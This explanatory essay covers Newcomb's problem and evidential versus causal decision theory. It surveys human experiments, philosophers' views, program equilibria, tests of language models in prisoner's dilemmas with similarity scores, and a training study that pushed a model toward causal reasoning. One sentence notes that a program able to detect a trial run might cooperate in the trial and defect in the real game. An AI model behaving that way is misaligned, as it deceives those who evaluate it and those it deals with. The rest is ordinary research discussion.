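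Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule that would have predicted 70 per cent of the one-boxers and 71 per cent of the two-boxers from their earlier answers. They chose the rule using the same 40 people, so it would probably be less accurate for new people. Even so, it suggests that an experimenter could replace the fictitious program with a real one, much as the mouse-tracking researchers tried to do.

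### How much the wording matters

Other studies have found very different proportions of one-boxers. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* describes a 1979 experiment in which 17 of 19 participants took one box, and reports two new experiments. In the new experiments, participants imagined being offered $1,000 on a game show. A machine that had made two million predictions without a mistake had already put $1 million in their bank account if it had predicted that they would refuse the offer, so refusing corresponds to one-boxing.

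In the first experiment, 84 of 99 people (84.8 per cent) refused the $1,000. In the second, 31 of 92 (33.7 per cent) did. The researchers had made three changes. They added a sentence explaining that the machine collected its information before the show. They asked participants what they would receive if the machine was wrong, whereas in the first experiment they had asked only about correct predictions. They also recruited people through a different website.

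The researchers think the questions about mistakes mattered most, because they remind people that the money is either in the account or not. That is plausible, but all three things changed at once, so the experiments can't separate their effects. The researchers also excluded about 71 per cent of the people they recruited in each experiment, mostly for failing attention or comprehension checks, so we can't infer much about the general public from either figure.

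Participants also imagined waking up the next day, unable to remember what they had chosen. A causal theorist would hope to learn that she had refused the money, since this would mean she was probably rich. But in the second experiment, 56 of the 61 people who took the $1,000 preferred to learn that they had taken it. Philosophers who defend CDT reach the two-boxer's answer by distinguishing good news from good effects, but this result suggests that most of these participants didn't.

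### Naito and Shirado's experiments

The largest of these studies paid people according to what they chose. In *AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards*, Naito and Shirado (2026) ran four studies with 1,305 participants, registering their plans before collecting any data. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted that the participant would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. Participants had to pass a comprehension check, and knew that nobody could change the contents after the prediction. They learned nothing about the AI's accuracy.

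The AI in these studies never actually predicted anyone's choice. In the first study, the experimenters programmed it to "predict" one-boxing every time, so everyone who took only Box B received $3 but could have received $4 by taking both boxes. The studies therefore measure how people respond to the idea of being predicted.

For comparison, other participants in the first two studies learned that a random device had determined the contents of Box B. The third study used imaginary situations, some with a predictor and some without.

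| Study | What supposedly determined the outcome | Share who took one box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (200 people) | Random wheel | 26.0% |
| | AI | 41.0% |
| 2 (601 people) | Random generator | 15.3% |
| | AI, no conversation | 45.0% |
| | AI, after a conversation | 42.0% |
| 3 (303 people, imaginary cases) | No prediction | 10.6% |
| | AI | 26.7% |
| | Human expert | 36.6% |

When Naito and Shirado combined the first two studies, the supposed AI predictor multiplied the odds of one-boxing by 3.39 (95 per cent confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). The odds are the number of one-boxers for each two-boxer. In the first study they were 41 to 59 with the AI and 26 to 74 with the wheel, so the AI roughly doubled them. In the second study it raised them more than fourfold. The AI clearly increased one-boxing, but the size of the effect seems to depend on details of the presentation.

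In the random conditions, the wheel's result didn't depend on the participant, so neither EDT nor CDT recommends taking one box and leaving $1 behind. Yet between 15 and 26 per cent of people did so. Some may have misunderstood the task or enjoyed the gamble. The same was probably true of some one-boxers who faced the AI, so we can't attribute all of their choices to the prediction.

In the second study, participants who talked to the AI were not measurably more likely to take one box than those who had only read that an AI would predict them. They exchanged eight messages with a chatbot, which asked about an expensive purchase and their attitude to luck, then described their personality and claimed to know what they would do next.

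Participants in the third study considered situations closer to ordinary life. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer you a job, based on a prediction of whether you will interview elsewhere, and you must now decide whether to accept an interview with another company. Declining it corresponds to one-boxing. People were somewhat more likely to make one-boxing choices when a human expert had made the prediction than when an AI had, so the effect is not limited to AI predictions. But these choices had no real consequences for participants, and other motives could affect them. One participant, for example, didn't want to work for a company that used AI in this way.

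### What the one-boxers believed

Greater trust in the AI does not seem to explain why some participants one-boxed. In the second study, after choosing but before seeing what was in Box B, participants estimated how often the predictor would match their choice in 100 fresh attempts. The average was about 62 per cent for the AI and 50 per cent for the random generator. One-boxers and two-boxers who faced the AI gave similar estimates, and the differences were not statistically significant.

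These estimates are too low to justify one-boxing under EDT. If R is the AI's accuracy, one box is better when

```
3R > 1 + 3(1 − R)
```

which means that R must be above 2/3. At 62 per cent, one box is worth $1.86 and both are worth $2.14. Some individuals gave higher figures, but a typical participant who applied EDT to her own estimate would have taken both boxes.

Naito and Shirado suggest that people form an expectation of what they will do, assume that the AI predicted it, and then act to stay consistent with it. They call this *predictive binding*. The evidence is indirect, since they didn't ask participants about it but inferred it by fitting models to their choices. A model that mixed causal and evidential reasoning fitted best, though only slightly better than a purely evidential one, and a purely causal model fitted clearly worse. In the best model, people seemed more inclined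 to reason evidentially when they faced the AI than the random generator, but the estimated probability that this difference was real was only 82.6 per cent.

The participants' own explanations are more varied, and they show that people can take one box without reasoning as an evidential theorist would. One wrote that, assuming the AI was highly accurate, committing to Box B was the only way to get the most money. Another thought the AI would expect a cautious choice, and took one box to outwit it. If the AI had expected that, Box B would have been empty and this participant would have earned nothing.

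### Choosing again after seeing the result

In the fourth study, 201 people made the same choice five times and saw the result after each round. For 100 of them the AI always predicted one-boxing, and for the other 101 it always predicted two-boxing. None of the participants knew this in advance.

The share of one-boxers stayed about the same in the first group. In the second group, where one-boxers found nothing in Box B, it fell from about 52 per cent in the first round to 31 per cent in the last. As people switched to taking both boxes, the AI's apparent accuracy rose from 48.5 to 69.3 per cent, although its prediction never changed. The participants were adapting to the AI, but someone who saw only this record might think the AI was learning about them.

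Naito and Shirado emphasise that 31 per cent is still about twice the share who took one box with the random generator in the second study. They conclude that people can keep believing in the AI's predictive power after it fails repeatedly. But repetition also gives participants another reason to take one box, because those who don't know that the prediction is fixed may hope that one-boxing now will lead the AI to predict it later. CDT can recommend one-boxing for that reason.

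### Philosophers' answers

Professional philosophers are more inclined to take both boxes. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey, 31 per cent of the 1,071 philosophers who answered the question accepted or leaned towards one-boxing, and 39 per cent two-boxing. The others gave a different answer or were undecided. Among 48 specialists in decision theory, 21 per cent favoured one box and 73 per cent favoured two, according to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*.

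The specialists know the arguments best, so their agreement is some evidence for their view. But the survey doesn't show whether studying decision theory persuaded them or whether people who already favoured two-boxing were more likely to specialise in it. The question was also about an imaginary case, and they might choose differently with real money.

### From what people choose to what they should choose

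*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* questions whether most people take one box, since its second experiment found a majority for two boxes. Taking one box also may not show that people find evidential reasoning natural, because one-boxers may half-believe that their choice affects the contents. Both doubts weaken an argument that a defender of EDT might make, that a good theory should respect a widespread intuition in favor of evidential reasoning.

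The philosopher Dilip Ninan has pointed out that even a small credence in such an influence can make CDT recommend one box. Let k be a participant's credence that her choice determines what is in the box. If it does, one-boxing gains her the difference between the large prize and the small one. If it doesn't, one-boxing costs her the small prize. The break-even points are

```
standard prizes:   999,000k = 1,000(1 − k),  so k = 0.001
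Naito and Shirado: 2k = 1(1 − k),            so k = 1/3
```

Ninan's explanation suits the million-dollar stories better than Naito and Shirado's experiment. People could easily believe they had a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing what was already in the box, at least if the story includes a mysterious and nearly infallible predictor. It is much less likely that two in five of Naito and Shirado's participants thought they had a one-third chance of doing so.

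Participants' earnings can't settle the question either. Naito and Shirado calculate that one-boxing reduced earnings by between 10.7 and 42.9 per cent, but the experiment's design produces this loss. Of the 401 people who faced the AI in the first two studies, 42.9 per cent took one box and so gave up $1 each. That is 10.7 per cent of what the group would have earned by taking both boxes if the AI always predicted one-boxing, and 42.9 per cent if it always predicted two-boxing. In both cases, the prediction is the same whoever is choosing.

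If the predictor judged 90 per cent of each group correctly, one-boxers would average $2.70 and two-boxers $1.30. Causal and evidential theorists disagree about what such averages prove. Naito and Shirado don't call the one-boxers irrational, because they think one-boxing can be reasonable for someone who regards the prediction and the act as linked. We can't settle whether people, or language models, should act on such a link by counting how many do.

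## Agents that predict each other

The predictors considered so far make a forecast, act on it and have nothing more to decide. In other problems, two agents both choose, and each one's payoff depends on what the other does. If they reason alike, each one's choice is evidence about the other's, even without data such as brain scans or library records.

### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Suppose two runs of the same computer program play a prisoner's dilemma. They read the same description of the game but can't communicate, and each tries to maximize its own points. The table gives the points for one run.

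| | The copy cooperates | The copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −1 |
| Defect | 2 | 0 |

To cooperate is to pay 1 point so that the copy gets 2. Let m be the probability that the two choices match, and assume that it is the same given either choice. Under EDT, the values are

```
V(cooperate) = m × 1 + (1 − m) × (−1) = 2m − 1
V(defect)    = m × 0 + (1 − m) × 2    = 2 − 2m
```

EDT therefore recommends cooperating when 4m > 3, or m > 0.75. CDT uses the same credence p that the copy will cooperate, whatever the run itself does.

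```
U(cooperate) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1
U(defect)    = p × 2 + (1 − p) × 0    = 2p
```

Defecting is 1 point better for every p, so CDT recommends it even against an exact copy. Two copies that defect get nothing, whereas two that cooperate get 1 point each. EDT recommends cooperating with an exact copy. So does FDT, because the same procedure produces both choices.

Exact copies of an agent can make different choices. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, usually pick each word partly at random, so two runs with the same prompt may reach different conclusions. If each run independently cooperates 90 per cent of the time, the two make the same choice in 82 per cent of games (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

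CDT's advice to defect also depends on the copies being selfish. If a run values a point for its copy at a fraction s of a point for itself, cooperating loses it 1 point and gives its copy 2 points, which it values at 2s. CDT therefore recommends cooperating once s is above 1/2. In the version of Newcomb's problem with a simulated participant, caring a thousandth as much was enough, because the prize was so much larger than the cost.

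### Whether the dilemma is a Newcomb problem

Lewis argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that the dilemma is "two Newcomb Problems side by side, one per prisoner". Neal illustrates the claim with two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, who have each authorised a payment of $1 million to the other. On the day of the payments, a change in company policy lets each of them replace the payment she authorised with one of $1,000 to herself. They have no time to talk, will never meet again, and care only about their own money.

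| Alice's payoff | Sue leaves the payment alone | Sue pays herself |
|---|---|---|
| Alice leaves the payment alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Alice pays herself | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem. The $1,000 is the visible box, and Sue's payment is the opaque one. Alice can't affect whether Sue sends it, but if they think alike, Sue's choice is evidence about Alice's. For Lewis, these two conditions are enough to make this a Newcomb problem, even though Sue isn't trying to forecast anything and may choose at the same moment as Alice.

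Let R₁ be the probability that Sue cooperates given that Alice does, and R₂ the probability that Sue defects given that Alice does. EDT recommends that Alice leave the payment alone if the average of R₁ and R₂ is above 0.5005, the same threshold as in Newcomb's problem. But a predictor in Newcomb's problem can adjust its forecasts to make the corresponding probabilities equal, while Alice can't change R₁ or R₂. If R₁ is 0.2 and R₂ is 0.9, EDT values cooperating at $200,000 and defecting at $101,000. Neal suspects that some followers of EDT would cooperate with Sue in this case, yet would hesitate to take one box in Newcomb's problem with the same probabilities, which would give them an 80 per cent chance of leaving with nothing.

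Ahmed argues that the tickle defence needn't remove this evidence, because Alice and Sue may share a way of deliberating as well as an inclination. Neal agrees that EDT and CDT conflict in this case, though he thinks Alice should defect.

Neal disagrees with Lewis about which Newcomb problem the dilemma resembles. Sue may be a rough simulation of Alice, but she is an equally good simulation of Mary or any other embezzler of the same type, so nobody has predicted what Alice in particular will do. Neal therefore compares the dilemma to his impersonal problem, in which the predictor fills everyone's box or nobody's depending on what most people do. Alice's choice is evidence about Sue only because it is evidence about the share of people like her who cooperate.

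This evidence gets weaker as Alice learns more about such people. Suppose her opinion is what it would be if she had watched 2a embezzlers in this position, and half of them had cooperated. Then her own choice moves her credence that Sue will cooperate up or down from 1/2 by

```
δ = 1 / (4a + 2)
```

With millions at stake, EDT recommends cooperating if δ is above 0.0005, so Alice would have to know the equivalent of about 1,000 cases before EDT recommended defecting. In the game for points, a player gains only twice as much from the other's cooperation as she gives up by cooperating, so δ would have to be above 0.25, which requires the other player to be very similar. Someone who starts by treating every rate of cooperation as equally likely has a δ of only 1/6, so EDT already recommends that she defect against a stranger. EDT therefore recommends cooperation much less widely than the million-dollar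 examples suggest.

If both embezzlers defect, they leave with $1,000 each instead of $1 million, which looks like the old complaint that two-boxers aren't rich. Neal answers it as he did for the impersonal problem. Among randomly paired embezzlers from one group, defectors get $1,000 more on average, and cooperators do better only if we combine groups that cooperate at different rates. Alice can't choose her group, so Neal thinks she should defect. He suspects that people who find this wrong are morally judging two characters who, by stipulation, care nothing for each other.

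He adds a voting example in which EDT has a less appealing implication. A voter supports the liberal candidate. She is tolerant, which inclines people to be liberal, and conscientious, which inclines them to be conservative. She thinks other conscientious people decide whether to vote much as she does, while everyone else decides on impulse. If she votes, she should expect a higher turnout among conscientious people, most of whom support the other candidate. Under EDT, she should therefore stay at home, even if voting is no trouble. Under CDT, she may also have reason to stay at home, but only because one vote is so unlikely to matter. Knowing her own character doesn't help the evidentialist here, because the voter still doesn't know how other people with that character will decide.

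Neal's distinction is weaker against an exact copy. Sue tells Alice about embezzlers in general, but a second run of a program with the same prompt predicts the first run about as specifically as anything could. Settling the dispute over classification also doesn't resolve the main disagreement, since a causal theorist will defect against the copy too.

### Programs that read each other's code

Copies can cooperate for purely causal reasons if each can read the other's code before it acts. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program, and each program receives the text of the other as its input. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. This short program is enough for the prisoner's dilemma:

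```
if the other program's text is identical to mine:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

If both players submit it, the texts match and each player gets 1 point. A player who submits anything else faces a program that defects, so she gets at most 0. CDT allows this choice because her program affects what the other program does. Like Gauthier's readable agents, she gains by having a disposition that others can see, but comparing two texts is much easier than judging someone's character.

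Tennenholtz showed that the same method can support a wide range of outcomes, including very unequal ones, as long as each player gets at least what she could guarantee on her own, which here is 0. For example, one program might always cooperate and the other cooperate only 60 per cent of the time, if each program's text is exactly what the other is written to check for. The first player then averages 0.2 points and the second 1.4. The first player can't do better by changing her program, because she would then get nothing.

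Matching the text exactly is fragile because an extra space, a comment or a renamed variable makes two programs differ, even if they would behave identically in every game. If two people who both want to cooperate write this program separately, their programs will probably defect against each other.

A natural repair is to run the other program and do whatever it does. But if both programs work this way, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and neither ever finishes. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a way out:

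```
with probability 0.05:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    run the other program against this one, and do what it does
```

When two such programs meet, each run has a 5 per cent chance of stopping the chain by cooperating. One eventually does, after 20 runs on average, and every program above it in the chain copies that choice, so both players always cooperate.

To see why nobody gains by submitting something else, let q be the probability that a rival program cooperates against this one. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability 0.05 + 0.95q, and the rival's average score is

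```
2 × (0.05 + 0.95q) − q = 0.1 + 0.9q
```

The rival scores most, 1 point, when q is 1. A program that always defects scores only 0.1. The 5 per cent could be any other figure below one half, although a smaller one makes the programs run for longer. Two such programs still cooperate even if they are written in different styles or use different percentages.

This design still requires each side to run the other's program faithfully. A program that could detect a trial run might cooperate in the trial and defect in the real game. Companies are also unlikely to share the complete workings of the agents that negotiate for them. In practice, an agent may know only that another agent tends to reason as it does.

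### When another agent might follow

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, define an equilibrium for agents with this kind of knowledge. Suppose all the players use the same strategy and one of them considers switching. In standard game theory, she assumes that the others won't switch, but here she assumes that each of them will make the same switch with probability b and otherwise keep the original strategy. The original strategy is a *similarity equilibrium* if, under this assumption, no switch would benefit her.

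In the game for points, there are two switches to check.

```
both defect, one considers cooperating:
    b × 1 + (1 − b) × (−1) = 2b − 1,  compared with 0 for staying

both cooperate, one considers defecting:
    b × 0 + (1 − b) × 2    = 2 − 2b,  compared with 1 for staying
```

If b is above 1/2, an agent gains by switching to cooperation, so mutual cooperation is the only similarity equilibrium. If b is below 1/2, an agent gains by switching to defection, so mutual defection is the only similarity equilibrium.

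The earlier threshold of 0.75 was for m, the chance that two choices match. They differ because agents can match without being similar. Two people who each toss a coin to decide will match half the time, although neither follows the other. In general, if the other agent follows with probability b and otherwise does what it would have done anyway, then, averaged over one's own two choices, the chance of a match is

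```
m = b + (1 − b)/2 = (1 + b)/2
```

When b is 1/2, m is 0.75, so the two thresholds correspond to the same degree of connection. But an agent that learns only that another is "60 per cent similar" can't tell whether to cooperate, because it should if the figure is b but not if it is m.

At b = 0, a similarity equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by switching alone. At b = 1, the players are exact copies and must use whichever common strategy is best for them all. For values of b in between, some games have no similarity equilibrium. In one example, two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5, and the cheaper one takes customers from the other. If b is below 0.5, each seller is tempted to undercut any shared price above $2. If b is above 0.4, a seller at $2 would rather raise its price to $5 in the hope that the other follows. So no price is stable when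 b is between 0.4 and 0.5.

The definition relies on a kind of reasoning that causal theorists reject. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that someone who follows CDT and regards similarity as mere correlation will defect no matter how high b is. They offer the equilibrium mainly as a description of how language models behave.

### Nine models and a similarity score

To test the description, Kundu and colleagues had nine language models play a single prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs were 1 point higher than in the table above, which doesn't change the thresholds. The prompt asked each model to maximise its own points and gave it a score, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten, for how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own. The other agent would see the score too. The researchers collected ten answers from each model at every score, as well as answers to a prompt that didn't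 mention similarity.

| Model | No mention of similarity | As the score rises from 0 to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Defect | Change from always defecting to always cooperating, which they reach at scores of 60 to 80% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Defects | Defects at every score |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Defects | Cooperates most, 70% of the time, at a score of 80%, then falls to 0% |
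| GPT-4o | Mixes the two acts | Still mixes them, and cooperates slightly more |

Without a score, eight of the nine models defected almost every time. The exception was GPT-4o, by far the oldest. Most of the others were small or inexpensive, so the results may not hold for the most capable models.

The models' written reasoning helps explain the exceptions. GPT-5.4 mini argued that defecting is better whatever the other agent does, so an agent with the same reasoning would defect too. Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes argued this way at 100 per cent. Both reached the causal theorist's conclusion from the same fact that led the other six models to cooperate.

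Models also interpreted the score differently. Many treated it as the probability that the other agent would choose as they did and assumed that it would otherwise defect, which gives a threshold of 50 per cent. In one answer at 80 per cent, Claude Haiku 4.5 instead assumed that the other agent would otherwise do the opposite, which makes the score equivalent to m and raises the threshold to 75 per cent. At exactly 50 per cent, two answers from Kimi K2.6 to the same prompt both calculated that the acts were equally good, but one cooperated because mutual cooperation was within reach and the other defected because that was safer.

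Changes to the payoffs had roughly the effect that the equilibrium predicts. When Kundu and colleagues raised the benefit of the other agent's cooperation from 2 points to 5 or 10, the threshold for b fell to 1/5 or 1/10. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then nearly always cooperated once the score reached 10 to 30 per cent. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10 does not change the threshold, and it made no real difference to the models' choices. With more reasoning effort, Gemini's switch from defecting to cooperating became sharper and moved close to 50 per cent.

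Other results fit the equilibrium less well. When the prompt described the agents as "20 per cent different" instead of "80 per cent similar", Gemma defected unless the difference was zero, and Claude always defected. In a three-player game, DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42 per cent of the time, and Claude stopped cooperating. The equilibrium doesn't explain this drop, because each extra contributor in that game adds the same amount to everyone's payoff, so only the expected number of followers matters and the threshold is still 1/2. Kundu and colleagues point out that if each of the other two players follows with probability 1/2, both follow only a quarter of the time, but that doesn't affect the threshold.

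A second language model sorted the reasons the models gave. Maximising their own points was a major reason at every score, and concern for the total was rare. As the score rose, the models more often gave the argument that similar reasoners would reach the same decision, which appeared in up to 96 per cent of answers in some conditions. This suggests that the models didn't cooperate out of kindness, though a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its answer.

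### Scores made of noise

A similarity score is a reason to cooperate only if it is evidence about how the other agent will choose in this game. To test whether models noticed this, Kundu and colleagues told them the score came from one of several sources, including exam questions, moral dilemmas, a personality test and problems in decision theory. Two of the sources were pure chance. In one of these, an outside process tossed a coin many times for each agent, ignoring anything the agent produced, and the score was how often the two sequences matched.

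Agreement between coin tosses is no evidence of how another agent reasons, so an agent following either EDT or CDT would defect however high the score. Only DeepSeek and Gemma largely ignored the score, and even they cooperated about 25 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively, when the coins or dice matched perfectly. Gemini and Claude cooperated much as they did with any other score. In general, the models' choices depended little on whether the source was relevant, despite their being urged in the prompt to think hard about it.

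This weakens the case for calling the six cooperative models evidential reasoners. An agent that cooperates because of matching coin tosses is responding to the word "similar" rather than to evidence. Some people in Naito and Shirado's experiments likewise gave up a dollar when a random wheel had filled the box. The models' behaviour changed with the payoffs, which shows that they did calculate, but many of them used an irrelevant number.

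Kundu and colleagues also measured how similar five of the models actually were, and had them play with those scores. On a scale where mutual defection is 0 per cent of the possible gain and mutual cooperation is 100 per cent, the results depended heavily on the source.

| Source of the score | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 73% |
| Personality test | 71% |
| Decision theory problems | 43% |
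| Expert exam questions | 2% |

The models cooperated less when the score came from decision theory problems, which are the most relevant of the four, than when it came from a personality test. The exam score led to almost no cooperation because the models rarely gave the same answers. When they instead judged how similar they were from each other's exam answers and explanations, they rated their similarity much higher and achieved 62 per cent of the gain.

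More cooperation isn't always a sign of better judgement. GPT-5.4 mini defects at every score, so a model that cooperates with it because the score is high will lose. Cooperation may also harm people outside the game, for instance if the two agents are sellers who keep their prices high.

### What models say about decision theory

Other researchers have asked models directly about such problems. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes the test DTBench, created by a team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It has 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them written by Oesterheld. Of these, 407 have objectively correct answers and test whether a model understands the theories. Random guessing would score 40 per cent on these, and the test's creators think a perfect or nearly perfect score is possible. The other 130 questions ask for the model's own view,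 such as whether to take one box.

Models that do better on the first group tend to give answers that agree with EDT on the second. Oesterheld and colleagues first found this pattern, and Kundu and colleagues note that Anthropic saw it again when testing its model Claude Opus 4.7. A 2026 comparison found that the correlation between the two scores was 0.8 across all the models, 0.97 among Anthropic's and only 0.55 among OpenAI's, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

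The pattern doesn't show that better reasoning leads to EDT. Among Anthropic's main models, the preference for EDT was just as closely related to release date, so anything else that changed between models could be responsible. Newer models may have learned from more online writing that favours one-boxing, or from the output of other models that already favoured it. Their answers may also follow the views they attribute to experts. In one informal test, a Claude model took both boxes by default, but only one when instructed to ignore what philosophers think. Most human specialists in decision theory, who also know the subject well, take two boxes.

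A model that "agrees with EDT" doesn't necessarily accept EDT, because the questions rarely distinguish EDT from FDT and similar theories, which also recommend taking one box and cooperating with copies. When researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 100 times each which decision theory is correct, both named FDT every time.

### How training can favour CDT

Training can also push a model the other way. In August 2026, researchers used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself, with the same payoffs as in the game for points. The researchers told the model in its prompts that the other player had the same weights (the numbers that determine how a model responds) and was reading the same instructions.

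For each prompt, the model produced a group of 16 answers. Each answer's grade was the average number of points its choice would earn against the other 15. Training then made answers with grades above the group's average more likely and those with grades below it less likely.

| Cooperating answers out of 16 | Grade for cooperating | Grade for defecting | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.47 | 1.60 | 0.75 |
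| 8 | −0.07 | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 4 | −0.60 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

In every mixed group, defecting answers score above the average and cooperating ones below it, so the training makes defection more common and the average falls from one row to the next. A group in which everyone cooperates has the highest average, but no answer in it scores above that average. Comparing each answer with its group's average cancels the benefit of cooperating together, which EDT counts, and leaves only what an answer gains when the other 15 stay the same, which CDT counts. If the grade had come from a game against a copy that always made the same choice, cooperating would have earned 1 and defecting 0, and the training would have favoured cooperation.

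The training also reinforces the reasoning that leads to a choice, because the reasoning is part of the answer. The researchers tested whether this changed what the model said about decision theory in general. After 70 rounds of training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to answer that CDT is the correct theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 changed the other way.

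The new view was not consistent. Before training, Kimi never agreed that cooperating with a copy is irrational, and afterwards it agreed in 18 out of 20 answers. But when asked whether an online community that favours cooperation recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, it answered no all 20 times, both before and after training. The training seems to have made the model more likely to give causal arguments without giving it a settled position.

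The researchers present this as a demonstration that the effect can happen, and they chose a very simple setting where it would be easy to observe. They think companies are very unlikely to train their models on dilemmas against exact copies. In more varied games with several agents, the pressure towards CDT might be much weaker, although there could be far more training. Companies might also be able to reverse the effect easily by training a model to reason the way they want. The researchers have no good estimate of how large the effect would be in ordinary training. Newer models tend to give more EDT-like answers, which suggests that other influences have been stronger so far.
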